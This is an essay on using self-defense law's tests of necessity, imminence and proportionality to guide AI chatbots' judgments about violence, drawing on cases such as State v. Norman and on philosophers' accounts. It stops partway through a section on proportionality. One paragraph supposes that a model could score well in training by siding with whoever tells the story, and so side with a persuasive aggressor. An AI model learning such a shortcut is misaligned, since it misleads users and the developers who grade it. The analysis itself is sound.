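# Self-defense law's tests of force as guidance for AI judgments about violence

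## Legal tests of force and what it means to give them to an AI model

Self-defense law is the part of criminal law that determines when a person may use force against another to prevent harm. Courts apply it to fights, break-ins and killings, and people now ask AI chatbots the same kind of question. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that during an argument outside a bar, a stranger shoved him with both hands, and he responded with a punch that knocked the stranger to the pavement. He asks who was in the wrong.

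A model that has only the principle that violence is bad can't give the user a good reply. Both men used force, so by that principle both were wrong. If the model ranks them by the damage they did, the user comes out worse, even if the stranger was drawing back his fist and only the punch stopped him. The principle also gives the model no reason to ask whether the stranger kept coming after the shove, whether the user could have stepped back inside, or who started the fight. A lawyer would want to know all of this before giving an opinion, because any of it could change the answer.

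Lawyers sort such facts with four tests:

- **Necessity** is the requirement that no milder means would have stopped the threat.
- **Imminence** is the requirement that the threatened harm is about to happen.
- **Proportionality** is the requirement that the harm done in defense is not excessive compared with the harm threatened.
- **Reasonable belief** is a belief about the danger that a reasonable person in the same situation could have held, even if it later turns out to be mistaken.

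Legislatures rarely list the four tests together. Alaska's statute puts most of them in one sentence, which allows a person to use nondeadly force "when and to the extent" they reasonably believe it necessary against what they reasonably believe to be someone else's unlawful force. Imminence appears in the statutory definition of "force", which includes the threat of imminent bodily impact. According to LibreTexts' *Self-Defense*, a textbook chapter on Alaska criminal law, most self-defense statutes are based on necessity and proportionality, and disputes in Alaska are mostly about necessity. The chapter also describes self-defense laws as "a series of legislative value judgments" about the use of violence to prevent harm. Giving the tests to an AI model therefore also gives it some value judgments.

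### Justification and excuse

Self-defense that passes the tests is a justification, which means the act was permitted. An excuse means the act was wrong but the person should not be blamed for it; insanity is the usual example. LibreTexts explains that in Alaska, a defendant whose force was justified has committed no crime. Some other jurisdictions have a partial defense, often called "imperfect self-defense", for people who sincerely but unreasonably believed they were in danger. It can reduce the charge without clearing the defendant.

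The difference between justification and excuse also affects whether the stranger could lawfully hit back. People may defend themselves only against unlawful force, which is why someone under lawful arrest may not fight the officer off. The stranger therefore had no right to hit back if the user's punch was justified, but he did if the user merely had an excuse, such as a delusion that made him mistake a friendly wave for an attack, because the punch was still unlawful. Theorists disagree about whether a reasonable mistake justifies force or only excuses it. American law generally treats force used under such a mistake as justified, even though the supposed attacker was harmless.

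A chatbot's wording can blur the difference between justification and excuse without anyone noticing. "You were within your rights" is a justification, while "You shouldn't have hit him, but anyone might have panicked" is closer to an excuse. If a reply offers only sympathy, the user can interpret it as whichever he prefers, and he may act on that interpretation the next time somebody shoves him.

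### What a specification is and how companies train with it

A specification is a written statement of how an AI model should behave. Its developer uses it to train the model and to judge the model's answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes one called the Model Spec. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its own a constitution and describes it in *Claude's Constitution* as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

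*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) outlines how such texts enter training. People and AI models evaluate a system's outputs against a list of specifications, typically written by the developer, and the developer refines the system step by step so that its outputs fit them better. For the bar fight, the developer might assemble many similar questions and have the model write several answers to each. A grader with the relevant passage at hand would rank the answers, and training would then make answers like the highly ranked ones more likely. After enough rounds, the model should answer that way without being given the passage, although some systems also retrieve the text and reason about it before they reply.

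The grader is often a model too. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it reported that Claude uses the document to write conversations where it might be relevant, to write replies that follow it and to rank possible replies. The company can train later models on all of this, so a single badly worded clause can do a lot of damage. If a clause required graders to mark down any approval of violence, they would mark down a correct statement that the punch was lawful, and the model would learn to stop making such statements.

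Good wording does not guarantee good behavior either. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can lag behind the text, can teach something by accident and can never cover every situation. It adds that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then fail in new situations. For example, if the narrator is the victim in most of the training stories about self-defense, a model could score well by siding with whoever tells the story. After training, it would also side with an aggressor who tells his story well.

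### Rules and standards

Whoever writes a specification has to decide how much to settle in advance. A rule fixes its conditions beforehand, while a standard, such as "reasonable force", leaves judgment to whoever applies it. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) gives a ban on exceeding 25 miles per hour as an example of a rule, and a ban on excessively high speeds in bad weather as an example of a standard.

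*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the classic account of the trade-off, argues on economic grounds that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later judges what they did. When people can cheaply find out what a rule means for them, their conduct is also more likely to reflect that rule than to reflect a standard that gets its content only after they act. On this account, rules and standards differ in whether the law gets its content before or after people act. That difference is separate from how complex the law is, and a rule can run to many pages.

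Rules catch some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. "Never punch someone who has only shoved you" would be easy to follow and easy to grade, but it would condemn a man for punching an attacker who is shoving him toward a flight of concrete stairs. Self-defense law avoids such results by relying heavily on standards, expressed in words like "reasonably" and "necessary."

The developer of an AI model writes a norm once and the model may apply it in a vast number of conversations, which on Kaplow's reasoning is an argument for rules. But a language model can read a long, muddled story in seconds, so applying a standard takes little time or money. Rane mentions a prediction by legal scholars that algorithms able to weigh every circumstance will one day erase the distinction between rules and standards, but is wary of letting algorithms decide guilt.

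Consistency is still hard to achieve. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models of the time the whole OpenAI Model Spec and asked them whether particular answers complied with it. Any two of the models agreed only about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. The models are now old, and the researchers built their scenarios to force a choice between two legitimate values, so the figure probably overstates disagreement on everyday questions, but a dispute over whether a punch was justified is much closer to those scenarios than to an everyday question.

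Adding more written rules creates a different problem, because the rules can conflict. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, broke the Model Spec into 405 instructions and had a language model search for pairs that no answer could satisfy together. The model reported 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one pair, the first instruction is to leave alone whatever the user did not ask to change, and the second is to produce code that runs. The two conflict when a user asks for comments to be added to a broken program and wants only the code back. Five conflicts among 405 instructions is not many, but each instruction looked sensible until a particular request triggered both. A clause on self-defense could conflict in the same way with a clause on comforting distressed users.

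Both companies have recently begun to rely more on the model's judgment. Anthropic reserves fixed prohibitions for a few especially high-stakes behaviors and otherwise prefers to explain its reasons. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganized the company's guidance around five values and asked for good judgment where instructions don't cover a case. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the update also dropped most of the rules on style. A developer who asks for good judgment still has to tell graders how to recognize it. For violence, the legal tests offer a middle course because they set the questions in advance and leave the answers to whoever has the facts.

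### Three uses of the law

A model can draw on self-defense law in three ways that are easy to confuse.

The model can use the law as **information for the user**. If the man from the bar asks whether the police could charge him, the model reports what the law provides where he lives. It needs to know where that is, and it may get the law wrong, but it takes no position on whether the law is good.

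The model can use the law as **a standard for its own judgment** of what people did. The man wanted such a judgment when he asked who was in the wrong. He may have no interest in the law, and the matter may never reach a court. The legal tests are still useful because they direct the model to the facts that matter: what the stranger was about to do, what else the man could have done, how hard he hit, and what he could see at that moment.

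The model can also treat the law as **a limit on what it helps with**. Suppose the man adds that the stranger drinks there every Friday, and asks how to hit him so that he stays down. Nobody is about to attack anyone. According to LibreTexts, the law permits neither retaliation nor preemptive strikes, and the proper course is to go to the police or a court. A model that observed this limit would decline to explain how to hit the stranger and would offer to help write the police report.

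The three can lead to different conclusions about the same event. A model might tell the man that his punch was probably lawful in his state but that he should have walked away. It might explain to a law student exactly when the law allows killing in self-defense, but refuse to give the same details to someone who has just named a target.

What follows is mainly about verdicts, because they leave whoever writes a specification the most freedom and give the model the least to go on. The model can check legal information against a statute, but it can't check a verdict that way, and it lacks most of what a court relies on. A court can hear both men and their witnesses. If doubt remains, the burden of proof decides the case. In Alaska, the prosecution has to disprove self-defense beyond a reasonable doubt, and if it can't, the defendant goes free. A chatbot usually has one man's account, typed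 after the event. OpenAI acknowledges the general difficulty when it writes that the assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. A specification that borrowed the tests without the procedure around them would have to say what the model should do when the facts that decide a test are missing.

### The proposal to borrow from law

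Since 2024, researchers have suggested that developers hold AI behavior to the reasonable person standard, under which a court compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. Rane, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that AI research should make this an explicit goal. A broader program, called legal alignment since 2026, aims to design AI systems that act in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Kolt and colleagues, who come from law, computer science and neighboring fields, present legal alignment as a minimum that other approaches to alignment can build on.

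Both proposals deal mainly with what an AI system itself does. Kolt and colleagues, for example, describe a system that markets a product without making fraudulent claims, as a law-abiding human seller would. Judging a fight between two other people puts the model in a position closer to a juror's than to a defendant's. Jurors already apply the self-defense tests to the conduct of strangers after the fact. The chatbot has to decide whether the man outside the bar could reasonably have believed that another blow was coming, and its own answer also has to be one that a reasonable adviser would give after hearing only his side.

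## Necessity and imminence: when force may be used at all

The man outside the bar has a defense only if he had to punch the stranger and had to do it at that moment. Most American courts treat these as two requirements, necessity and imminence, and apply both to every use of force in self-defense, from a push to a gunshot.

Necessity concerns the alternatives to force, so the punch was unnecessary if the man could have ended the matter by holding the stranger at arm's length. Imminence concerns the timing of the attack. The Supreme Court of North Carolina's *State of North Carolina v. Judy Ann Laws Norman* (1989) relies on a dictionary definition of imminent danger as immediate danger that "must be instantly met" and that a person can't guard against by calling for help or for the protection of the law. The last part of that definition is about alternatives, which helps explain why people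 confuse the two requirements.

An attack can be imminent even when force is unnecessary. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (Allhoff, 2019) describes a Florida taxi driver whose drunk passenger came at him with a knife. As Allhoff tells it, the driver was still in his seat and could have driven away, but he shot and killed the passenger.

Force can be necessary even when no attack is imminent. In *Cracking Self-Defense's Intractable "Difficult Cases"*, Funk (2021) imagines that Andrew and Victoria live on a remote ranch with no telephone. Nobody could cross the surrounding desert on foot, and all the water comes through one pipe from the nearest town. Andrew beats Victoria, announces that he will drive to town, shut off the water and let her die of thirst, and gets into the car. She shoots him as he drives past the house. Her death was days away, but this was her last chance to prevent it.

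Allhoff, who wants to abolish the imminence requirement, concedes that cases like Victoria's do not come up in practice. The closest real cases involve people who live with someone who has promised to hurt or kill them, and judges disagree about whether those people had an alternative to force.

### Two ways to word the timing requirement

Illinois's self-defense statute, which is typical of the common-law tradition, allows force that a person reasonably believes necessary against someone else's "imminent use of unlawful force." The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, does not use the word "imminent." Under the text in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code section 3.04*, force is justifiable when the actor believes it is "immediately necessary" to protect himself against another person's unlawful force "on the present occasion."

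Illinois requires the attack to be close in time, while the Code requires the need for defense to be immediate. The difference matters when the last chance to stop an attack comes well before the attack. The Code's drafters gave the example of an assailant who leaves to fetch reinforcements. He isn't about to hit anyone as he walks away, but the defender will have no chance once he returns with his friends. The Code allows the defender to disable him as he leaves, if nothing milder would work. Hawaii adopted this wording, and the official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Use of force in self-protection* adds that a defender need not wait for an assailant to load his gun. The phrase "on the present occasion" still rules out force against an attack that might come next month.

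The word "imminent" also leaves open whether the attack or the resulting harm has to be near. Allhoff imagines a hiker whose enemy is about to push him into a pit, where he will die of exposure two days later. Illinois permits deadly force only against imminent death or great bodily harm (or certain serious felonies), so on a literal reading the hiker may not shoot, because his death is still two days away. Someone who counts the push as the start of the killing would let him shoot.

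Legislatures can adopt the Code's timing test without the rest of the Code. Section 3.04 requires only that the actor believe the force is necessary. The New Jersey statute in New Jersey Courts' *Justification* (2023), a set of model jury instructions, uses "immediately necessary" but also requires the belief to be reasonable. Allhoff lists New Jersey, Arizona, Nebraska, Pennsylvania and Texas among the few states that follow the Code's approach. Most states require imminence and necessity separately.

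Judges can read the newer wording almost as strictly as the old. In *State v. Schroeder*, a 1978 Nebraska case, a prisoner owed $3,000 in gambling debts to a violent cellmate. The cellmate hinted that he might collect that night by raping him in his sleep. Schroeder lay awake for hours and then stabbed the sleeping man with a table knife. The majority saw only a threat and refused to legalize "preventive assaults." The dissenting judge thought that nobody could stay awake every night waiting for an attack, and that a jury could have found that the threatened rape would happen "on the present occasion." Allhoff agrees with the majority's result, but his reason is that there was no evidence Schroeder had reported the threat to the warden. Schroeder had earlier asked for a transfer, but the prison apparently ignored the request.

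### State v. Norman

Judy Norman's husband had abused her for about twenty years. According to the evidence at her trial, he beat her, put out cigarettes on her skin, forced her to support the family through prostitution and sometimes made her eat from the pets' bowls. She had left him several times, and each time he found her, brought her home and beat her.

In June 1985 the violence grew worse after police arrested Norman's husband for drunk driving. She told sheriff's deputies that he had been beating her all day. They replied that they needed a warrant to arrest him, and she said he would kill her if she had him arrested. She took an overdose of pills, and he told the paramedics to let her die. The next day she told him she would have him committed for treatment, and he said he would cut her throat before anyone could reach him. When she went to apply for welfare, he followed her and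 made her go home.

That evening her husband made her lie on the floor while he slept on the bed. Her grandchild began to cry, so she carried the baby to her mother's house. There she took a pistol from her mother's purse, walked back, and shot him in the back of the head. She felt his chest, found that he was still breathing, and fired twice more.

The trial judge did not let the jury consider self-defense, and the jury convicted Norman of voluntary manslaughter, for which she received six years in prison. A lower appeals court ordered a new trial, but the state's supreme court reversed that order. The judges had to decide only whether a jury could have found that she was justified.

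The majority held that it could not. Her husband was asleep, and he had not begun an attack just before he lay down. Norman had "ample time and opportunity" to prevent further abuse by other means. A psychologist had testified that Norman believed her death was inevitable, but the majority distinguished believing that death is inevitable at some indefinite time from believing that it is imminent. The judges also feared that if predictions of future violence were enough, wives could lawfully kill abusive husbands based on their own testimony about what the husbands would probably do. They added that no evidence showed he had ever injured her in a way that came close to threatening her life.

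Justice Martin dissented. He argued that the meaning of "imminent" depends on all the circumstances as the defendant saw them, not only on measurable time. He thought someone who has no escape and no moment of safety can reasonably regard the next attack as imminent, even while the attacker sleeps. Martin noted that Norman's daughter, the daughter's boyfriend, a police officer and even her husband's best friend had also described the abuse, and he argued that the jury should weigh such evidence.

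The majority's claim about other means is the weakest part of its argument, because it concerns necessity and the evidence was mixed. Norman had tried the police, a mental health center and the social services office, and none of them had protected her. But she had spent the previous night away from him, a therapist had discussed filing charges with her, and she had just walked to her mother's house and back. Reasonable jurors could have disagreed about whether she had other options, which supports Martin's view that a jury should have decided.

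Other courts have instead interpreted "imminent" broadly. According to the Maryland Appellate Blog's *Clear and Present Danger* (2017), Maryland's highest court held that a threat of inevitable harm can count as a threat of imminent harm. The case involved an abused wife who had hired a man to kill her husband, and the ruling concerned only imperfect self-defense. The court split four to three along gender lines, with the women in the majority.

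Ferzan's *Defending Imminence* (2004) cites Holly Maguigan's survey of cases in which battered women had killed. Three quarters of the killings took place during a confrontation, and 8% involved a sleeping man. A specification written mainly for cases like *Norman*, in which the abuser was asleep, would fit most users badly, though Ferzan rightly adds that the rarity of such cases doesn't settle what the law should allow.

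### The captive and the purpose of imminence

Paul Robinson, a criminal law scholar, devised a well-known hypothetical to test the imminence requirement. A kidnapper locks a man up and announces that he will kill him in a week. Each morning, when the kidnapper brings food, the captive could kill him and escape. If imminence is strictly a matter of time, the captive must wait until the kidnapper is about to kill him. Robinson's answer, which Ferzan quotes, is that the captive may act "as early as is required to defend himself effectively."

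How early the captive may kill his kidnapper depends on how many chances he will get. If today's visit is the only one, he has to kill today. If the kidnapper will come alone every morning, a strict reader could tell the captive to wait for the last visit, in case the police find him first. But the kidnapper could change his routine or bring a second man, so the captive can't know which visit will be his last chance.

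The example is also a weaker objection to imminence than it seems, because the kidnapping is already happening. Alaska requires imminence, but its statute, as LibreTexts reproduces it, counts confinement as force and allows deadly force when it is necessary against kidnapping. The captive therefore doesn't need to rely on the murder threatened for next week. If he weren't confined, he could report the death threat to the police.

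Several scholars, including Robinson, Robert Schopp and Allhoff, regard imminence only as evidence of necessity. The further off an attack is, the more chances the defender has to flee or get help, so force against a distant threat is rarely necessary. On this view, a court that knows force was necessary does not need to consider how soon the attack would have come.

Ferzan disagrees. She understands self-defense as a limited right to respond to aggression, which is narrower than a right to do whatever survival requires. She describes imminence as the "actus reus" of aggression, the legal term for the conduct that makes up a crime, as opposed to the state of mind behind it. In her account, there is nothing to defend against until the other person has done something that amounts to aggression, however great the need for force.

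She illustrates this with a case she credits to Larry Alexander. A man is having an affair with his friend's wife. The friend is jealous, always carries a gun and draws faster than the man does. The man is sure the wife will confess sooner or later and that her husband will then kill him on the spot. If necessity were the only test, the man could shoot his friend today, even though the friend has threatened nobody and doesn't know about the affair.

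Allhoff replies that the man could move to another state or seek police protection, so killing isn't necessary. He accepts that the man may shoot if there truly is no alternative, which is a serious drawback of his simpler rule. Allhoff could avoid this result by also requiring that the other person has shown an intention to attack, but he declines because this would add another condition to necessity.

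With that condition, the two camps would agree about more cases. Andrew on the ranch has beaten Victoria, told her how she will die and started the car, whereas the jealous friend has done nothing. They would still disagree about how certain a prediction of violence has to be, since Andrew might calm down on the road. Funk answers that any attacker might stop at the last second, even with his finger on the trigger. That is true, but a long drive gives a man many more chances to reconsider than a trigger pull does, so the delay before an attack is still evidence about whether it will happen.

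Waiting also puts the defender at risk. Ferzan recounts the case of Nelda Lane, a Texas woman who had already left her husband. He phoned to say he would track her down and gut her, and he told two friends of his plans. She paced all night, then drove eight miles and shot him in his sleep. The courts denied her a self-defense instruction and affirmed her murder conviction. Her fear was well founded, since abusers are often most dangerous when a woman leaves. But she was eight miles away and had a car, so it is hard to argue that killing him was the only way to stay alive that night.

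The best argument for keeping imminence, as Allhoff concedes, is the practical one that it restrains people who are too quick to decide that they have no choice. Imminence is also easier to check than necessity, because a witness can see a raised fist but not whether every alternative would have failed. Richard Rosen, who considers imminence a stand-in for necessity, has proposed a compromise in which the jury would apply the imminence requirement unless the defendant produced substantial evidence that the killing was necessary anyway. The same default would suit an AI model, which is usually even less able than a court to check a claim of necessity.

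### The initial aggressor

The initial aggressor, the person who started the conflict, loses some or all of the right to self-defense. Without this rule, a man could pick a fight, wait for his opponent to hit back and then claim to be defending himself.

The person who strikes first isn't necessarily the aggressor. In *State v. Abbott*, a New Jersey case that Allhoff describes, a dispute between neighbors over paving a driveway turned into a fistfight. Abbott landed the first punch, but the court held that the neighbors' son, who had come to confront him, may have been the aggressor.

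States also differ in how much of the right to self-defense an aggressor loses. Suppose a man starts a fistfight without meaning to do serious harm, his opponent pulls a knife, and the man kills him to save his own life. The commentary to Hawaii's statute allows the man to answer a deadly attack with deadly force if he had no safe retreat. This follows section 3.04, which withholds deadly force only from aggressors who provoked the other person "in the same encounter" in order to kill or seriously injure. In North Carolina, the same man has only imperfect self-defense and is guilty of at least voluntary manslaughter.

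An aggressor can regain the full right to self-defense by withdrawing. Under the traditional rule, he must in good faith stop fighting and make this clear to the other person through words or conduct. If the other person keeps attacking, that person becomes the aggressor. Outside the bar, the stranger who shoved first could have stepped back, raised his open hands and said that he was done. A punch thrown at him after that would have been unlawful, and he could have defended himself against the next one.

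The passage of time can also reverse the roles of aggressor and defender. In *State v. Mize*, an earlier North Carolina case, George Mize hid for most of a day from a man who was reportedly out for revenge. He then took a shotgun to the man's home, woke him and shot him. The state's supreme court called this a new confrontation, which made Mize's earlier fear irrelevant. The majority in *Norman* applied the same reasoning. Martin replied that a battered wife may be living through one continuing assault, in which case her husband is still the aggressor while he sleeps. The judges in *Schroeder* had also disagreed about whether a threat at bedtime and an attack expected later that night belonged to one occasion.

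### The facts each test needs

Users often state a conclusion, such as "I had no choice," and leave out the facts that would support it.

| Test | How a user might put it | Facts that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence | "He was coming at me." | What the other person was doing at that moment, how far away he was, whether he had a weapon within reach, and how long ago the last blow or threat was |
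| Necessity | "I had no choice." | Whether there was a usable exit, whether a push or a locked door would have stopped him, whether police or bystanders could have helped in time, and what happened when the user sought help before |
| Initial aggressor | "He started it." | Who first used or threatened force, what that person intended, and whether the other side escalated |
| Withdrawal | "I'd already backed off." | Whether the user really stopped, how he showed it, whether the other person could see or hear it, and what that person did next |

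Leaving out a few facts can make a shooting look like self-defense when it was not. In *Ha v. State*, a 1995 Alaska case in the LibreTexts chapter, a fisherman named Ha could truthfully have told a chatbot that he had shot first at a violent man who had beaten him, chased him with a hammer and sworn to kill him. The court accepted that a reasonable person in his place would have feared death or serious injury. But about thirteen hours had passed since the attack. Ha had meanwhile talked with his skipper and several acquaintances, and had not called the police. He then searched for the man for more than an hour and shot him in the back as he carried groceries home. The court ruled that Ha had no claim to self-defense.

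A model with only the short version should ask about the gap in time before giving a verdict, or say that its answer depends on that gap. The missing facts matter even more when a frightened person writes before anything has happened, because some of those facts can still change. Judy Norman believed that nobody could protect her from her husband. A model could explain to someone in her position how to get a warrant or protective order, and help her find somewhere to stay where he would not look.

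## Proportionality: how much force a threat justifies

Force that is necessary against an imminent threat can still be excessive. Suppose a thief takes a bicycle from a man's porch and starts to ride away. The owner has a broken leg, nobody else is in sight, and the thief ignores his shouts. The owner has a rifle, and only a shot will stop the thief. Shooting is therefore necessary to save the bicycle, but it fails the test of proportionality because death is far too great a harm to inflict over a bicycle.

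In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan explains that necessity and proportionality call for different comparisons. The owner judges necessity by comparing shooting with other ways of keeping the bicycle, and proportionality by comparing shooting with doing nothing. Proportionality can therefore demand more of a victim, who has to put up with the harm if his only effective defense is disproportionate. When force is ruled out as unnecessary, he has another way to protect himself. McMahan's own example is a vicious pinch that the victim could prevent only by killing the pincher.

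A user who tells a chatbot "it was the only way to stop him" is claiming that force was necessary. Whether the force was proportionate also depends on what the other person was about to do and how badly the user hurt him.

### Deadly and nondeadly force

Weighing each injury against each threat would be slow and unpredictable, so American law divides force into deadly and nondeadly and allows deadly force only against a few kinds of threats.

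A criminal code bill in the Maine Legislature defined deadly force as physical force that a person uses intending to cause death or serious bodily injury, or knowing that it creates a substantial risk of either. Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)* defines "serious bodily injury" as an injury that creates a substantial risk of death, disfigures someone seriously and permanently, or impairs a limb or organ for a long time.

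Under Maine's definition, whether force is deadly depends on what the person intended or knew, not on the outcome. If the stranger outside the bar had hit his head on the curb and died, the punch would still have been nondeadly force, unless the man meant to injure him seriously or knew the punch created a substantial risk of serious injury. A rifle shot meant to kill is deadly force even if it misses.

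Section 3.04 of the Model Penal Code, as Open Casebook reproduces it, allows deadly force only when the actor believes it is necessary to protect himself against one of four threats:

- death
- serious bodily harm
- kidnapping
- sexual intercourse compelled by force or threat

Some states add other serious felonies to the Code's list, according to the criminal law textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. Theft is not on the Code's list. Demanding a wallet at knifepoint differs from simple theft because the robber also threatens his victim's life.

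The shortcut makes the hardest part of proportionality work more like a rule. A model can conclude that the man outside the bar could not lawfully have stabbed the stranger over an ordinary shove, without having to weigh a life against bruises. But the shortcut gives little guidance on nondeadly force. Breaking someone's nose and pushing him away both count as nondeadly, and section 3.04 puts no limit on nondeadly force beyond necessity. Where the law requires a reasonable degree of force, a jury could still find the broken nose excessive.

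### Why proportionality does not mean equal harm

The Code's list already lets defenders do more harm than they face. A kidnapping victim may kill her kidnapper if nothing less would work, even if he plans to release her uninjured. In *Self-Defense* (1991), the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that a person may kill an attacker who would otherwise blind her or cut off her legs, although death is worse than either. She thinks nobody may kill to keep a wallet or a hat, and she leaves open whether a person may kill to prevent an attacker from cutting off only her left foot.

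Uniacke (2011), in *Proportionality and Self-Defense*, also replaces equal harm with "comparable seriousness", which counts the wrong the victim is fending off as well as the harm. This helps explain why rape is on the Code's list even when the rapist would leave no lasting physical injury. Her standard also distinguishes a thrown rock from a falling branch that threatens the same bruise, because only the rock involves a wrong.

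Scholars disagree widely about the limit. Funk contrasts Fiona Leverick, who would allow deadly force only against a threat of death, with Robert Schopp, who would allow it wherever it is needed to prevent a theft or a fairly minor assault. Leverick's limit would forbid a woman to kill a rapist even if she had no other way to stop him. Funk notes that this conflicts with every known self-defense law. Schopp's limit would let the owner of the bicycle shoot. Courts have occasionally gone as far as Schopp would. Funk cites a twentieth-century German case in which the court allowed a farmer to shoot a young fruit thief in the back.

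In *Proportionality in Self-Defense*, Steinhoff defends a position closer to Schopp's. He argues that an appeal to the supreme value of life can't rule out lethal defense of property without counterintuitive results, and that a thief doesn't necessarily have a right against being killed in defense of the property. But the police may recover a stolen bicycle and the owner can buy another, whereas nobody can undo a shooting, even if it seems unfair that the owner loses the bicycle because the thief is faster. Funk, in *Understanding the Role Values Play (and Should Play) in Self-Defense Law*, adds that Schopp considers only the defender's autonomy and ignores the risk that such a broad permission to use force would increase violence overall.

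### Rights, liability and the attacker's fault

Killing is normally about the worst thing one person can do to another, so a theory of proportionality has to explain why an attacker loses some of his protection and how much he loses.

Thomson's explanation starts from rights. She imagines a man who hates you and is trying to run you down with a truck. You can't outrun him, but you have an antitank gun. You have a right that he not kill you, and he will violate it unless you kill him. He therefore lacks a right that you not kill him. People often say that such an attacker has forfeited his right, but Thomson prefers to say that he lacks it, because many people think forfeiture requires fault. On her account, he also may not fire back and claim self-defense, because you would violate no right of his by blowing up the truck.

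Proportionality follows from the fact that some rights are weightier than others. The right not to be killed is much weightier than the right to keep your hat, so a man does not lose his right to life just because he is about to steal your hat.

On McMahan's account, a person morally responsible for a threat of unjustified harm can become liable to defensive harm, meaning that a defender who inflicts it does not wrong him. He is liable only up to a limit, and a defender who exceeds it acts disproportionately in what McMahan calls the **narrow** sense. Harm to people who are not liable, such as passersby, must meet a stricter test, which McMahan calls **wide** proportionality. A defender may inflict such harm only to prevent a substantially greater one.

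Liability differs from desert. McMahan argues in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that a person can be liable to harm only when someone has to suffer harm and hurting the liable person would help to prevent or repair it. A person who deserves harm may deserve it even if it prevents nothing. Once the stranger outside the bar is lying unconscious, the man may still feel that the stranger deserves a kick, but a kick would no longer protect anyone.

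Many philosophers also think that an attacker's degree of responsibility affects how much force is proportionate. Quong (2020) calls this the Responsibility Principle and rejects it. He defends the Stringency Principle, which holds that the limit depends on how weighty the threatened right is. In one of his examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2026) reproduces, Frank and Gary are each about to assault a different man with the same force. Frank is mildly drunk because his friends secretly spiked his drinks, while Gary is sober. Quong finds it implausible that Gary's victim may use more force in self-defense than Frank's.

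His principle is also easier to apply, because the man outside the bar could see a fist but could not know who had spiked the stranger's drinks. A chatbot that hears the story later will rarely know either.

### Innocent attackers, groups and bystanders

These accounts lead to different conclusions when the attacker is innocent. In another of Thomson's cases, a villain has injected the truck driver with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. She thinks you may still blow up the truck, because the driver has no right to kill you, however blameless he is. On an account like McMahan's, the driver isn't liable because he isn't responsible for what he does. Killing him would then be justified only if it prevented a substantially greater harm, and saving one life by taking another does not meet that condition. You would apparently have to let him run you over, which many people think is too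 much to ask.

Quong's proposed solution is that people may give their own lives extra weight, which can sometimes justify killing a person who threatens them but is not liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two problems with such views. The innocent person may then fight back with equal justification, and the theorist has to explain why the same extra weight doesn't permit killing a bystander. Thomson would let you deflect a man whom someone has pushed off a cliff toward you, even if this kills him, because he would violate your right by landing on you. Critics reply that by this reasoning a falling stone could violate rights too. Her defenders can answer that only moral agents have duties to violate.

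The law comes out close to Thomson, since a deluded attacker's force is still unlawful.

Groups raise a different difficulty, because each member may contribute very little. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a man holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in one liter of water. It takes 100 liters to drown the victim, so he would drown even if any one helper poured nothing. It seems plausible that the victim may kill at least one helper if he has to, but this would be impermissible if contributing so little protected each helper from deadly force.

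The Code's list avoids part of this difficulty because it refers to the harm the defender faces, not to each attacker's share of it. A man being kicked on the ground by five others can fear death even though no single kick would kill him.

How many attackers a defender may kill is harder to settle. The philosopher Frances Kamm would compare the threatened wrong with the harm to each wrongdoer separately. On her view, if killing each attacker is proportionate on its own, there is no limit to how many the defender may kill. Many philosophers find that unacceptable, especially if some attackers are only partly to blame, but they have not agreed on a replacement. Some would add up the badness of the deaths, so that killing enough attackers becomes disproportionate.

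Harm to bystanders counts for much more than harm to attackers. McMahan imagines a woman who can stop a would-be killer either by breaking his arm or in a way that breaks an innocent bystander's finger. She should break the arm, although it is the worse injury. In a harder case, two people are trying to kill her. She has a 99% chance of surviving if she kills them both, but she could be certain of surviving if she used a method that left them unharmed and killed a bystander. McMahan thinks she must accept the extra 1% risk. But bystanders do not have absolute priority. If she can avoid killing an attacker by giving a bystander a painful bruise, she should cause the bruise.

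Proportionality means something different in two other fields of law. In the law of war, as McMahan describes it, the term almost exclusively concerns weighing an attack's side effects on civilians against its aims, and harm to enemy soldiers generally doesn't count. A model that applied this meaning to a bar fight would leave out the harm to the attacker. In constitutional law, courts in countries such as Germany and Canada use a proportionality test to review government measures that restrict rights. They examine whether a measure has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether a milder measure would be enough, and whether the benefit outweighs the burden. The third question is a test of necessity, which self-defense law treats separately from proportionality.

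### A 10% chance of a gun

The examples so far mostly assume that the defender knows what will happen. Suppose instead that a woman carrying a pistol is arguing with a stranger in a parking lot when he puts his hand inside his jacket. She thinks there is a 10% chance he is reaching for a gun to shoot her and a 90% chance he is reaching for something harmless, such as his phone.

To keep the arithmetic short, we count each death as 100 units of harm and ignore other injuries. We assume that her shot would certainly kill him, and that if she waits and he does have a gun, he has an 80% chance of killing her.

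The expected harm of waiting is 0.10 × 0.80 × 100, or 8 units. The expected harm of shooting is 100 units, because he dies whether or not he has a gun, so waiting is clearly better. But even if she were certain that he had a gun, the expected harm would be only 80 units for waiting and still 100 for shooting. If every death counts equally, she could never justify shooting, even at a man who is about to open fire. Self-defense law plainly allows her to shoot in that case.

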